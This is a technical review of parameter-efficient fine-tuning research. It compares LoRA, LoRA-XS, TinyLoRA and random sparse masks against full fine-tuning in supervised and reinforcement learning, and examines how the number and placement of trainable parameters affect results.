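In the same kind of sweep for reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at every rank. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH with a simple algorithm similar to GRPO. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data already improved its maths, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning and did well over a wider range of learning rates. A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a harder set of about 103,000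 problems. The learning curves were almost identical for all ranks and for full fine-tuning, both on DeepMath and on held-out problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

Hugging Face repeated the comparison in the documentation for its training library, TRL. It trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on maths problems for 500 steps, and the reward curve for rank 1 matched the one for full fine-tuning. These curves show reward on the training problems, so they don't show whether the two models do equally well on new ones.

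Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems. Rank 1 scored 79.3% and full fine-tuning 77.3%. That difference is well within the noise, since three runs of full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% with a spread of 7.6 points. Surprisingly, ranks at the high end of the range failed completely. The table gives accuracy after one pass through the data, so larger batches mean fewer training steps.

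| Rank | 674 steps | 337 steps | 168 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same pretrained model. They tuned the learning rate for each rank, whereas Kazakov and Javat used one rate for all ranks, which they acknowledge could shift the boundary. Slow learning explains the drop at rank 8 but not the collapse at higher ranks. In Kazakov and Javat's training curves for the largest batch size, rank 8 improved steadily until training reached its step limit, while ranks 64 and above stayed near the floor throughout.

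*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a possible cause: the standard α/r multiplier shrinks the effective update as the rank grows. But Thinking Machines used the same multiplier with the same α and found nearly identical curves early in training at all ranks. A learning-rate sweep at ranks 128 and 256 in Kazakov and Javat's set-up would help show whether the multiplier is the cause.

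Their experiment on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, is stronger evidence against the idea that low ranks always suffice in reinforcement learning. The model solved 11.8% of the test puzzles after training with rank-8 LoRA, which has 22 million parameters, and 19.1% after full fine-tuning. It solved 20.6% after training with QuanTA, a method with 35 million parameters that builds each update from a chain of small tensors and can change a matrix in many more directions than LoRA. LoRA's small number of parameters cannot fully explain its lower score, because QuanTA also has few, less than 0.5% of the model's. However, each method was run only once, and the learning rate may again have favoured some methods over others.

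### What the bit estimate assumes

Thinking Machines expected rank-1 LoRA to be enough for reinforcement learning because each graded answer provides at most one bit of information. Grading 32 answers to each of 10,000 MATH problems therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA has 3 million parameters.

The one-bit limit follows from the form of the update. Each answer contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by its advantage (its score relative to the other answers for the same problem). Only the advantage depends on the checker, so the update cannot contain more information about what the checker rewards than the advantage does. Using this argument to predict how many parameters are enough requires several more assumptions.

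A right-or-wrong verdict on an answer gives a full bit of information only when right and wrong answers are equally likely. It gives about 0.47 bits if 10% of the answers are correct, and nothing if none are. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) found that on hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two DeepSeek models gave four equally good or bad answers to 83 to 97% of the prompts. Such prompts produce no gradient in GRPO. No number of trainable parameters helps a model that almost never gets a reward, and every adapter that Kazakov and Javat tried on Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 4% on the hardest DeepMath problems.

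The estimate also includes only information about the reward, but each update pushes the model towards the exact wording of the answers it happened to sample. This detail takes up capacity until it averages out over many samples. Enough capacity also doesn't guarantee that training finds a solution. A random mask of 150,000 weights could store about 300,000 bits, nearly as many as the estimate for the MATH run, yet a mask of that size did badly on the 1.5-billion-weight model in the experiments of Adewuyi and colleagues.

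Thinking Machines limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, because an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could get more information from each attempt. It applies the argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on about 5.3 million answers and so received at most 5.3 million bits, and predicts that low-rank LoRA could reproduce that model's result.

The estimate is an upper limit, and the number of parameters actually needed can be far lower. Measuring how much lower requires a method that trains fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA.

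### LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, reduced the count by freezing both LoRA matrices and training a much smaller one between them:

1. Split the pretrained matrix into its singular directions, W₀ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions that the layer reads from its input, the columns of U are directions that it writes to its output, and Σ holds the strength of each pair.
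2. Keep the r strongest pairs and freeze them.
3. Insert an r × r matrix R, with entries close to zero, so that the layer uses W₀ + UΣRVᵀ.
4. Train only R.

For each weight matrix, LoRA-XS trains an r × r matrix R. Each entry of R connects one of the weight matrix's main input directions to one of its main output directions. The number of trainable parameters is therefore r² per weight matrix, whatever the size of that matrix. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at rank 8, LoRA-XS trains 64 parameters and LoRA trains 16,000.

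Bałazy and colleagues varied the rank on RoBERTa-Large and averaged the scores over six GLUE tasks.

| What is trained | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-XS, rank 4 | 1,500 | 84.3 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 8 | 6,100 | 86.3 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 16 | 24,600 | 88.0 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 25 | 60,000 | 88.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 800,000 | 87.8 |
| All weights | 355 million | 88.2 |

About 25,000 parameters were enough here. The 60,000-parameter version outscores full fine-tuning almost entirely because of one task, RTE. Bałazy and colleagues took the scores for LoRA and full fine-tuning from earlier papers.

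Maths required more trainable parameters. With Mistral-7B trained on 100,000 worked maths problems, LoRA-XS scored 57.9% on GSM8K with 57,000 parameters, 63.2% with 230,000 and 68.0% with 920,000. LoRA scored 67.7% with 168 million. So in supervised fine-tuning on this task, the number of parameters LoRA-XS needs to match LoRA is somewhere below a million.

A separate test kept the number of trainable parameters at 1,500 and changed the frozen directions. The model's own singular directions scored 1.6 to 2.1 points higher than random ones on three tasks, and the same on SST-2. The choice of directions therefore matters at this size, but random ones still gave most of the performance. Bałazy and colleagues justify the singular directions by arguing that pretrained weights are roughly a sum of past gradients, which fine-tuning gradients resemble. That argument is loose because gradients average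 close to zero by the end of training, so the test supports the choice better than the theory does.

LoRA-XS still needs at least one parameter per matrix. TinyLoRA, which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removes this limit. It replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u, trains only the u weights, and shares them between matrices. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. If they all share a single weight v₁, training can only scale one fixed change to the entire network. Zhu and colleagues build their generalization bounds on this construction.

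### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. For each number of trainable parameters, they tried seven learning rates and averaged over three seeds. The model's score rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

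In 16-bit precision, the 13 parameters take up 208 bits. Training made three passes through about 7,500 problems with four answers each, so it supplied up to 90,000 verdicts. The update stored at most a fraction of a per cent of that information, which confirms that the number of verdicts greatly overestimates how much information the task requires.

For harder tests, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult maths problems. The next table shows results for the same 7-billion-weight model. The average covers six tests, two of which are not shown.

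| Trainable parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| All | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

In this table, 13 parameters recovered 66% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the maths-specialized model of the same size, needed more parameters. It started at 37.2 and averaged 43.7 with 196 parameters, 52.8 with 392 and 59.5 with full fine-tuning.

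### The size of the gain

The paper's text gives the 7-billion-weight model a starting score of 76% on GSM8K, but its table gives 88.2%. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning added 15 points if the model started at 76%, but only about 3 if it started at 88.2%, compared with 3.5 for full fine-tuning. Under either starting score, reinforcement learning scored 8 points higher than supervised fine-tuning at 13 parameters. The supervised score of 83% is an improvement if the model started at 76% and a decline if it started at 88.2%.

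Part of the explanation may be how the model chooses each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, Kulkarni and colleagues measured 88.0% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 64.9% with sampling.

The table's no-training row may also belong to a different model. Morris and colleagues took that row and the full-training row from Zeng and colleagues (2025), who trained base models, which have had no instruction training. The no-training scores of 88.2 on GSM8K and 64.6 on MATH-500 nearly match the 88.0 and 64.0 that Kulkarni and colleagues found for the base model with greedy decoding.

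Kulkarni and colleagues also found little room to improve the instruction-trained version. On MATH-500, even LoRA with about 81 million parameters added only 2.9 points, compared with the 10 points listed in the table for 13 parameters. Much of the table's gain may therefore come from comparing a trained instruction model with an untrained base model. The comparison between 13 and 100,352 parameters is more reliable because Morris and colleagues trained both models themselves. The larger adapter scored 4.5 points higher on average.

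### Repeating TinyLoRA on other models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained ten models with TinyLoRA under GRPO. The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, after training on MATH.

| Trainable parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 68.8 | 88.0 | 47.5 | 64.4 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 51.0 | 63.9 |
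| 16 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 68.6 |

Training a handful of parameters raised the sampled scores a lot but the greedy scores hardly at all. An update that makes the model favour its most probable answers more strongly would have this effect without teaching it any maths. The sampled scores also stayed below the untrained model's greedy scores, so simply switching the untrained model to greedy decoding gives a larger gain. LoRA at rank 32, which trains 81 million parameters, raised the sampled MATH-500 score by 28.5 points to about 72, well above the untrained model's greedy score. So even for this model, training a few parameters was far less effective than LoRA.

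Other model families gained less. With up to four parameters, the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by at most 1.9 points. Rank-32 LoRA raised the greedy GSM8K scores of the Llama and Mistral models by about 19 points, so those two had room to improve. Kulkarni and colleagues also searched the same small subspaces with Bayesian optimization, which needs no gradients, and found no larger gains. They conclude that the random subspaces of these models apparently lack a useful direction. Both searches covered only the range within which GRPO could move the parameters at a learning rate set by a formula, so a useful setting may lie outside it.

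Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to perform equally well, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Their learning-rate search may also have limited the performance of the smallest adapters. It went no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁴, while the formula of Kulkarni and colleagues gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ for one parameter and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for four. These learning rates are comparable only if both groups scaled their random matrices the same way.

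Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to reach 95% of their peak performance. They expect models with trillions of weights to need only a handful for many tasks. The trend may arise partly because larger models start closer to their peak, so they need less improvement to reach 95% of it. In the paper's table, the 7-billion-weight model before fine-tuning already has 96% of the GSM8K score it reaches with full fine-tuning, compared with 87% for the 3-billion-weight model.

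### Why reinforcement learning may need less capacity

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two training signals to what the model must store under each. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an example answer. The data doesn't separate the steps that make the answer correct from the author's phrasing and layout, so the model has to learn both.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and is trained on which ones succeed. Over many samples, the features associated with success add up and the others cancel out. With k answers per problem, the success-or-failure results supply at most k bits, while a single example answer of a thousand tokens can contain about a thousand bits. Morris and colleagues add that the model may already have the knowledge to solve the problems, so only its style has to change, for example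 towards longer answers.

Their GSM8K experiment fits this account but does not isolate it, because the supervised runs learned from answers the model had not written, while the reinforcement learning runs learned from the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might change the result. Mukherjee and colleagues saw sparse changes after supervised training on a model's own correct answers, which suggests that the source of the answers matters. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from the verdicts.

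### Thirteen parameters against 49,000 weights

Random masks did badly in RLVR with 49,000 trainable weights, nearly 4,000 times TinyLoRA's 13 parameters. Each TinyLoRA parameter changes whole matrices along their strongest directions, so at such small sizes the choice of directions may account for much of the result. That would be evidence against the claim that only the number of parameters matters.

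The two experiments differ in too many ways to serve as a controlled test. The masks that failed at 49,000 weights were in models of 0.5 billion weights, while TinyLoRA's best results come from models at least 14 times larger. Morris and colleagues report that very small updates improve only larger models. The starting scores and training lengths also differ.

The LoRA-XS experiment with 1,500 parameters comes closest to a controlled test, although it used supervised fine-tuning on RoBERTa-Large. Replacing the singular directions with random ones lowered scores by at most about two points. This suggests that TinyLoRA's advantage over masks comes mostly from changing many weights together, and less from using the strongest directions. A direct test would train TinyLoRA and a version with random directions on the same model with GRPO, each with 13 parameters and its own learning-rate search.

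## Where placement changes the result at equal count

TinyLoRA and a random mask differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the trained parameters' location. A cleaner test keeps the method and the number of trainable parameters the same and changes only where in the network those parameters are. Several groups have run this test or a close variant, and the result often changed with the location.

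### Attention or MLP matrices

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices, and many later papers followed them. In supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices at rank 256 (0.25 billion trainable parameters) did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLP matrices at rank 128 (0.24 billion), with a separate learning-rate sweep for each. Adapting both sets of matrices did no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone, although at rank 256 it raised the number of trainable parameters from 0.49 to 0.70 billion.

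Attention-only LoRA also did worse than MLP-only LoRA on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. It did worse on a small subset of OpenThoughts3 and in reinforcement learning on MATH too. Thinking Machines reports matched parameter counts only for the Llama comparison, and at equal rank attention-only LoRA has about half as many parameters as MLP-only LoRA. This difference is unlikely to explain the OpenThoughts3 and MATH results, because those tasks need little capacity. On MATH, rank-1 LoRA on all matrices matched full fine-tuning with 3 million parameters, and attention-only LoRA has more than that from rank 4 upwards.

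Thinking Machines suggests an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates early fine-tuning, when the weights have moved only a little. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to all the weights. The kernel K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ then measures how much a training step on token j changes the prediction of token i. This dot product is a sum over all weights, so the matrices with the most weights usually contribute the most to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold about four fifths of the weights in each layer. LoRA on all matrices roughly reproduces the kernel of full fine-tuning, but LoRA on the attention matrices alone leaves out the MLP terms at any rank. A random mask that draws from every matrix keeps a small sample of all the terms.

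*Method comparison* in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, includes a smaller test with matched numbers of trainable parameters. A PEFT developer added the test to check Thinking Machines' claim. The attention version adapts only the query and value matrices.

| LoRA on | Rank | Trainable parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value matrices | 32 | 9.2 million | 48.2% |
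| MLP matrices | 8 | 7.6 million | 50.3% |
| MLP matrices | 10 | 9.5 million | 51.3% |
| MLP matrices | 12 | 11.4 million | 52.2% |
| MLP matrices | 32 | 30.3 million | 54.8% |

In this test, moving the parameters to the MLP matrices raised accuracy by 3.1 points, almost as much as the further 3.5 points gained by tripling their number there. These are single runs on the developer's own machine, and the description mentions no separate learning-rate search. The MLP version also used about 2 gigabytes more memory at the same parameter count.

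### Choosing matrices by their alignment with the data

"Attention" and "MLP" are coarse categories. An attention module has query and key matrices, which determine the positions that information comes from, and value and output matrices, which determine what information moves. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, proposed a rule for choosing among these types. For a weight matrix W that receives the vector z, they compute the score

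‖Wz‖ / ‖Wz̃‖

where z̃ is a random vector with the same dimension and norm as z. A score near 1 means that the matrix amplifies real inputs no more than noise. A score well above 1 means that training has aligned the matrix with inputs of this kind. Hayou and colleagues average the scores over examples from the task and over all matrices of one type, then apply LoRA to the types with the lowest scores, where they expect the most need for adaptation. The calculation needs about one forward pass and no gradients, so it is much cheaper than a Fisher mask.

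On maths problems, the query and key matrices in Llama-3.2-1B had alignment scores of about 2.6, while all other matrix types scored between 0.9 and 1.4. The proof that alignment grows early in training covers only linear networks under simplifying assumptions, and it does not show that the least aligned matrices are the best ones to train. The evidence for that rule comes from experiments, including a test of the reverse rule, which picks the types with the highest scores.

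The next table shows the results of their GRPO experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems and tested it on GSM8K. "Gate", "up" and "down" are the three MLP matrices.

| LoRA on | Rank | Trainable parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 65.5% |
| Query, key, value | 16 | 4.6 million | 71.5% |
| Query, key, value | 25 | 7.2 million | 72.1% |
| Query, key, gate (highest scores) | 16 | 6.9 million | 71.4% |
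| Value, output, down (lowest scores) | 16 | 6.9 million | 74.5% |
| Value, output, down (lowest scores) | 25 | 10.8 million | 75.0% |
| Up, gate, down | 16 | 11.0 million | 73.6% |

The two sets with 6.9 million parameters differ by 3.1 points. By comparison, raising the rank from 16 to 25 added only about half a point to each of the two sets that Hayou and colleagues tested at both ranks. Two of the three types in the best set are attention matrices, so the weakness of attention-only LoRA in this model may come from the query and key matrices rather than from attention as a whole.

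The differences were smaller in supervised fine-tuning on maths problems, where Hayou and colleagues tried five learning rates for each placement. With 44 million parameters on Qwen3-1.7B, adapting the lowest-scoring matrix types gave 75.4% on GSM8K, and adapting the MLP matrices gave 75.0%. With 27.5 million, the lowest-scoring types gave 75.2% and the highest-scoring types 74.6%. These differences could easily be noise, because a GSM8K result near 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Only the set of query, key and value matrices was clearly worse, at 69.5%. Its smaller parameter count (18.4 million) is probably not the reason, because adapting all seven types with 69.7 million parameters gave 73.9%, lower than the best set with 27.5 million.

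The best choice also varied between models. On ANLI, with ranks adjusted to equalize parameter counts, LoRA on the lowest-scoring matrix types clearly beat both MLP-only and attention-only LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B. On Llama-3.2-1B it only tied with MLP-only LoRA, and attention-only was again far behind. When Hayou and colleagues used the same score to choose layers instead of matrix types, the results were inconsistent.

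### Training a single layer

In a cruder test, Adewuyi and colleagues trained only the first or only the last layer of each Qwen2.5 model with RLVR, and compared the results with full fine-tuning and with one random 1% mask. The random mask did better than either single layer on every model and task.

They describe this as a comparison at a fixed budget of 1%, but one layer holds about 3% of the weights, according to the models' published dimensions (15 million of 490 million in the smaller models and 47 million of 1.5 billion in the larger one). Either they trained only about a third of the layer, or the layer had three times as many trainable weights as the mask. In the second case, the mask performed better with fewer parameters, which is stronger evidence that count alone does not determine performance.

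A bigger problem is that Adewuyi and colleagues list a learning rate for every density but none for the single-layer runs. If gradients were equally large everywhere, Adam would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a 3% subset such as a single layer. The 1% mask's rate of 10⁻⁴ would then be too high for a layer, and the full fine-tuning rate of 10⁻⁶ would be far too low. In practice, gradients differ between layers, so only a separate search can find the right rate. The experiment also used only one mask and one training seed.

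The first and last layers may also have been poor choices. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one layer at a time in vision-language-action models, which control robots, with the rest of the model frozen. Training any one of several later layers in the action expert, the part that produces the robot's movements, worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Single-layer training also matched full fine-tuning on three precision tasks with real robots. One layer can therefore have enough capacity, but the result depends on which layer is trained.

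Later layers also mattered most in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), which studied models that reason about images. Freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning removed the gains, while freezing the early layers gave better results than training the whole model. Freezing only the late layers still leaves far more trainable weights than a 1% mask does, so having too few trainable parameters cannot explain the missing gains.

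The changes that unrestricted reinforcement learning makes do not always show which layers to train. In the visual reasoning models, it mostly changed the middle and late layers, which fits the freezing results. In the language models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, it spread its changes over nearly all weight matrices, and only the normalization layers hardly changed. A random mask includes 1% of every layer, so it covers whichever layers turn out to matter. Spreading the parameters is therefore a sensible default when the best layer is unknown.

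### When the best place depends on what changed

The clearest evidence that the best layers to train vary comes from image classification. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large dataset, then fine-tuned them on a small amount of data that differed in a specific way. They compared training each block of layers alone with training all the weights, and ran each setting with three learning rates and three seeds.

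The best block depended on the kind of difference:

- When the images were corrupted, for example by blur or noise, training the first block worked best. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the best block reached 82.8% and full fine-tuning 79.9%.
- When the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, such as different kinds of vegetables, a middle block worked best. On one such dataset, Entity-30, the scores were 81.2% and 79.3%.
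- When the relation between image and label changed, the last layer worked best. In one test, Lee and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label y with 9 − y. Training the last layer reached 93.8% and full fine-tuning 85.9%.

On tissue images from different hospitals, where lighting varies, training only a vision transformer's input embedding layer reached 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On satellite images from different regions, training only the last three layers reached 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning and 36.0% for the embedding layer alone.

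Training one block outperforms full fine-tuning partly because the datasets are small. With few examples, training all the weights can overfit and overwrite useful knowledge. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between training only the first block and full fine-tuning narrowed as the number of training images grew. Dataset size helps explain why training fewer weights can help, but not why one block works and another fails.

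In another experiment, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of location by adding random noise to the weights of one part of a trained ResNet-26 and then retraining only one part. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
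| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part always restored accuracy to about 92%, while retraining another part usually fell far short. The parts have different parameter counts, but this makes the result more convincing. The third block is the largest, since the number of channels in ResNets for CIFAR-10 usually doubles from one block to the next, yet retraining it could not repair damage to the first block.

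Lee and colleagues use a two-layer network to show why the best layer to train depends on what changed. The network is f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose each input x changes to Ax for some invertible matrix A, and the labels stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels the change exactly, but changing v may not be enough, because the old first layer can discard information in the new inputs. Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every output should be multiplied by a number t. Replacing v with tv achieves this, but changing B may not be enough. For example, if all the entries of v are positive, the network can't produce the negative outputs that a negative t requires.

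They also looked for a way to predict the right layers without trying each block. Their better rule divides the norm of each weight tensor's gradient by the norm of the tensor and gives tensors with a larger ratio a higher learning rate. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets they tested, but generally did worse than tuning only the best block. In the noise experiment, it gave the damaged block the highest learning rates.

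The experiments do not include a random mask. Such a mask would contain some weights from the damaged block, but in a small network there may be too few to repair it.

### Networks without pretraining

Without pretraining, the kind of parameter can matter much more. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) randomly initialized image networks and trained only the batch-normalization parameters. Batch normalization standardizes the values in each channel (one feature map in a layer), multiplies them by a trainable number γ, and adds a trainable number β. Training can therefore only rescale and shift the features that random weights produce.

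Training only the 8,300 batch-normalization parameters of ResNet-110, 0.48% of its total, gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training all 1.7 million parameters gave 93.3%, and guessing gives 10%. The deepest network, with 866 layers, reached 82% when only its roughly 65,000 batch-normalization parameters were trained.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether any set of parameters this size would work as well by training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the batch-normalization parameters γ and β. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the random weights was 17 to 21 points lower in their detailed results, though their summary reports a larger gap, 56% against 82%. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the model's five best guesses for 32% of images when γ and β were trained, and for at most 4% when random weights were trained. Scattering the random weights over the whole layer, rather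 than giving two to each channel, did not help. In the CIFAR-10 networks, matching γ and β took 8 random weights per channel in shallow networks and 16 in deep ones, four to eight times as many.

A parameter that controls a whole feature is apparently more useful than one that changes a single input to it. Training set γ close to zero for between a quarter and a third of the channels, which switches off features that are of no use. But training γ and β was not the best use of the parameter budget either, since small ResNets with about as many weights in total, all trainable, scored up to 5 to 10 points higher.

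Frankle and colleagues used the standard training settings without searching for better ones for batch-normalization training, so the random weights may have had an unsuitable learning rate, as random masks often did in fine-tuning. A gap of around 20 points seems too large for this to explain fully, but only a learning-rate sweep could confirm that.

The choice of individual weights can also matter without pretraining. In *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained ResNets on ImageNet with about 74% of the weights removed. With ResNet-34, winning tickets, found by repeated training and pruning, reached 74.2% accuracy, slightly above the full network's 73.8%. They also shuffled the ticket's mask within each layer, which kept the number of weights per layer the same, and this random mask reached 68.7%. Adewuyi and colleagues cite this result as a case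 in which random masks fail.

Sometimes, though, a selection rule matters only for how many weights it chooses in each layer. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work on SNIP and GraSP, which choose weights at the start of training. Shuffling their masks within each layer made little difference, while shuffling the masks of winning tickets hurt performance a lot.

### What pretraining changes

In the experiments on networks without pretraining, the frozen or removed weights contribute little, because the weights outside a ticket are zero and the frozen weights in the batch-normalization experiment are random. The trainable parameters have to learn the whole task, so it matters how much each one controls. In a pretrained model, the frozen weights already compute useful features, and the trainable ones only have to adjust how the model uses them.

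A comparison from supervised fine-tuning supports this view. Bias terms shift whole features, much as β does. Yet when Ploner and Akbik fine-tuned RoBERTa, training a random subset of parameters worked slightly better than training about the same number of bias terms, so controlling whole features no longer gave an advantage. The comparison is loose, because bias terms have no equivalent of γ, and the architectures, tasks and tuning also differed.

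Adewuyi and colleagues also suggest that random masks work because pretraining spreads knowledge across the weights. All three of their models were pretrained, so they have no comparison without pretraining. A direct test would train one architecture twice with the same masks, from random weights and from pretrained ones, with a separate learning-rate search for each.

Placement can still matter after pretraining. Lee and colleagues also started from trained networks, and the location of the trainable parameters determined whether fine-tuning worked, because the mismatch between the old and new data was concentrated in one part of the network.

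### Conditions for placement to matter

Placement had the largest effect when the trained parameters could not affect the source of the problem. In the noise experiment, training the wrong block lowered performance by up to 65 points. Freezing the late layers of a visual reasoning model removed the gains from reinforcement learning. Placement also mattered a lot in networks without pretraining, where performance depended more on each trainable parameter.

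Training the wrong types of matrix in a pretrained language model lowered scores by less, usually two to six points. The sets that did worst all contained the query matrices and left out most or all of the MLP matrices. The PEFT test suggests that extra parameters can make up for part of such a gap.

In pretrained language models, placement usually mattered little once the trained parameters covered the MLP matrices throughout the network. MLP-only LoRA then did about as well as LoRA on all matrices, and choosing placement by alignment score gave no measurable gain over it in supervised fine-tuning on maths problems. ANLI on Qwen2.5-0.5B was an exception, where choosing by score clearly beat MLP-only LoRA. Random masks drawn from every matrix also cover the MLP matrices. But covering them is not always necessary, at least for language-understanding tasks with little training data. Xu and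 Zhang used random masks on only the query and value matrices and still matched full fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples.

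## Why an arbitrary subset can suffice

Full fine-tuning moves each weight only a little, and the model improves through the combined effect of these small movements. A subset of the weights can have the same effect if its weights move further. The subset's success therefore depends on whether its weights can move far enough without making training unstable.

### Progress per training step

Because Adam moves each trainable weight by roughly the learning rate η, one step lowers the loss by about

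η · Σ |gᵢ|

summed over the trainable weights, where gᵢ is the gradient of weight i. Let q be the share of the whole model's sum that belongs to the trainable weights. To match the predicted progress of full fine-tuning, the subset needs a learning rate 1/q times as high.

If all gradients were equally large, q would equal the density for every subset, and all subsets of the same size would be equally good. If a few weights account for most of the sum, q is high for subsets that include them and near zero for subsets that don't, so the choice of weights matters.

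For a random mask, q is close to the density in both cases, because large random draws all contain nearly the same proportion of the influential weights. The success of random masks therefore does not show that gradients are evenly distributed across the weights.

The next table compares the predicted learning rates with the best ones that Adewuyi and colleagues found in RLVR and that Xu and Zhang found on the sentiment task SST-2. All rates are multiples of the rate for full fine-tuning of the same model.

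| Density | Predicted | Qwen2.5-0.5B, RLVR | Qwen2.5-1.5B, RLVR | OPT-13b, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

On OPT-13b, the best learning rates roughly match the prediction down to the sparsest mask, which scored 95.1 on SST-2 against 94.9 for full fine-tuning. The match is approximate because Xu and Zhang tested only powers of ten. In RLVR, the best rates are lower than predicted when 0.01% or less of the parameters are trainable. The first-order argument explains why sparse masks need high learning rates, but not why the Qwen models could not use the rates it predicts.

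According to Miahi and Belilovsky, the size of Adam's step for a weight depends mainly on how consistent the weight's gradient is over time, and hardly on how large the gradient is. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves little. Tiny gradients are an exception, because Adam adds a small constant (usually 10⁻⁸) to the number it divides by. A gradient of 10⁻¹², for example, shrinks the step to about a ten-thousandth of η. Neither effect changes the prediction for random masks, because a random mask contains the same mixture of weights with consistent and inconsistent gradients as the whole model.

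### Uneven gradients

Gradients in pretrained models are very uneven. In *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the gradient in one layer of RoBERTa-Large on the inference task MNLI and found that the largest 1% of its components held 99% of its norm. When the same network started from random weights, the gradients were more even and the largest were about 100 times smaller. They conclude that pretraining narrows the search for a solution to the few directions with extreme gradients.

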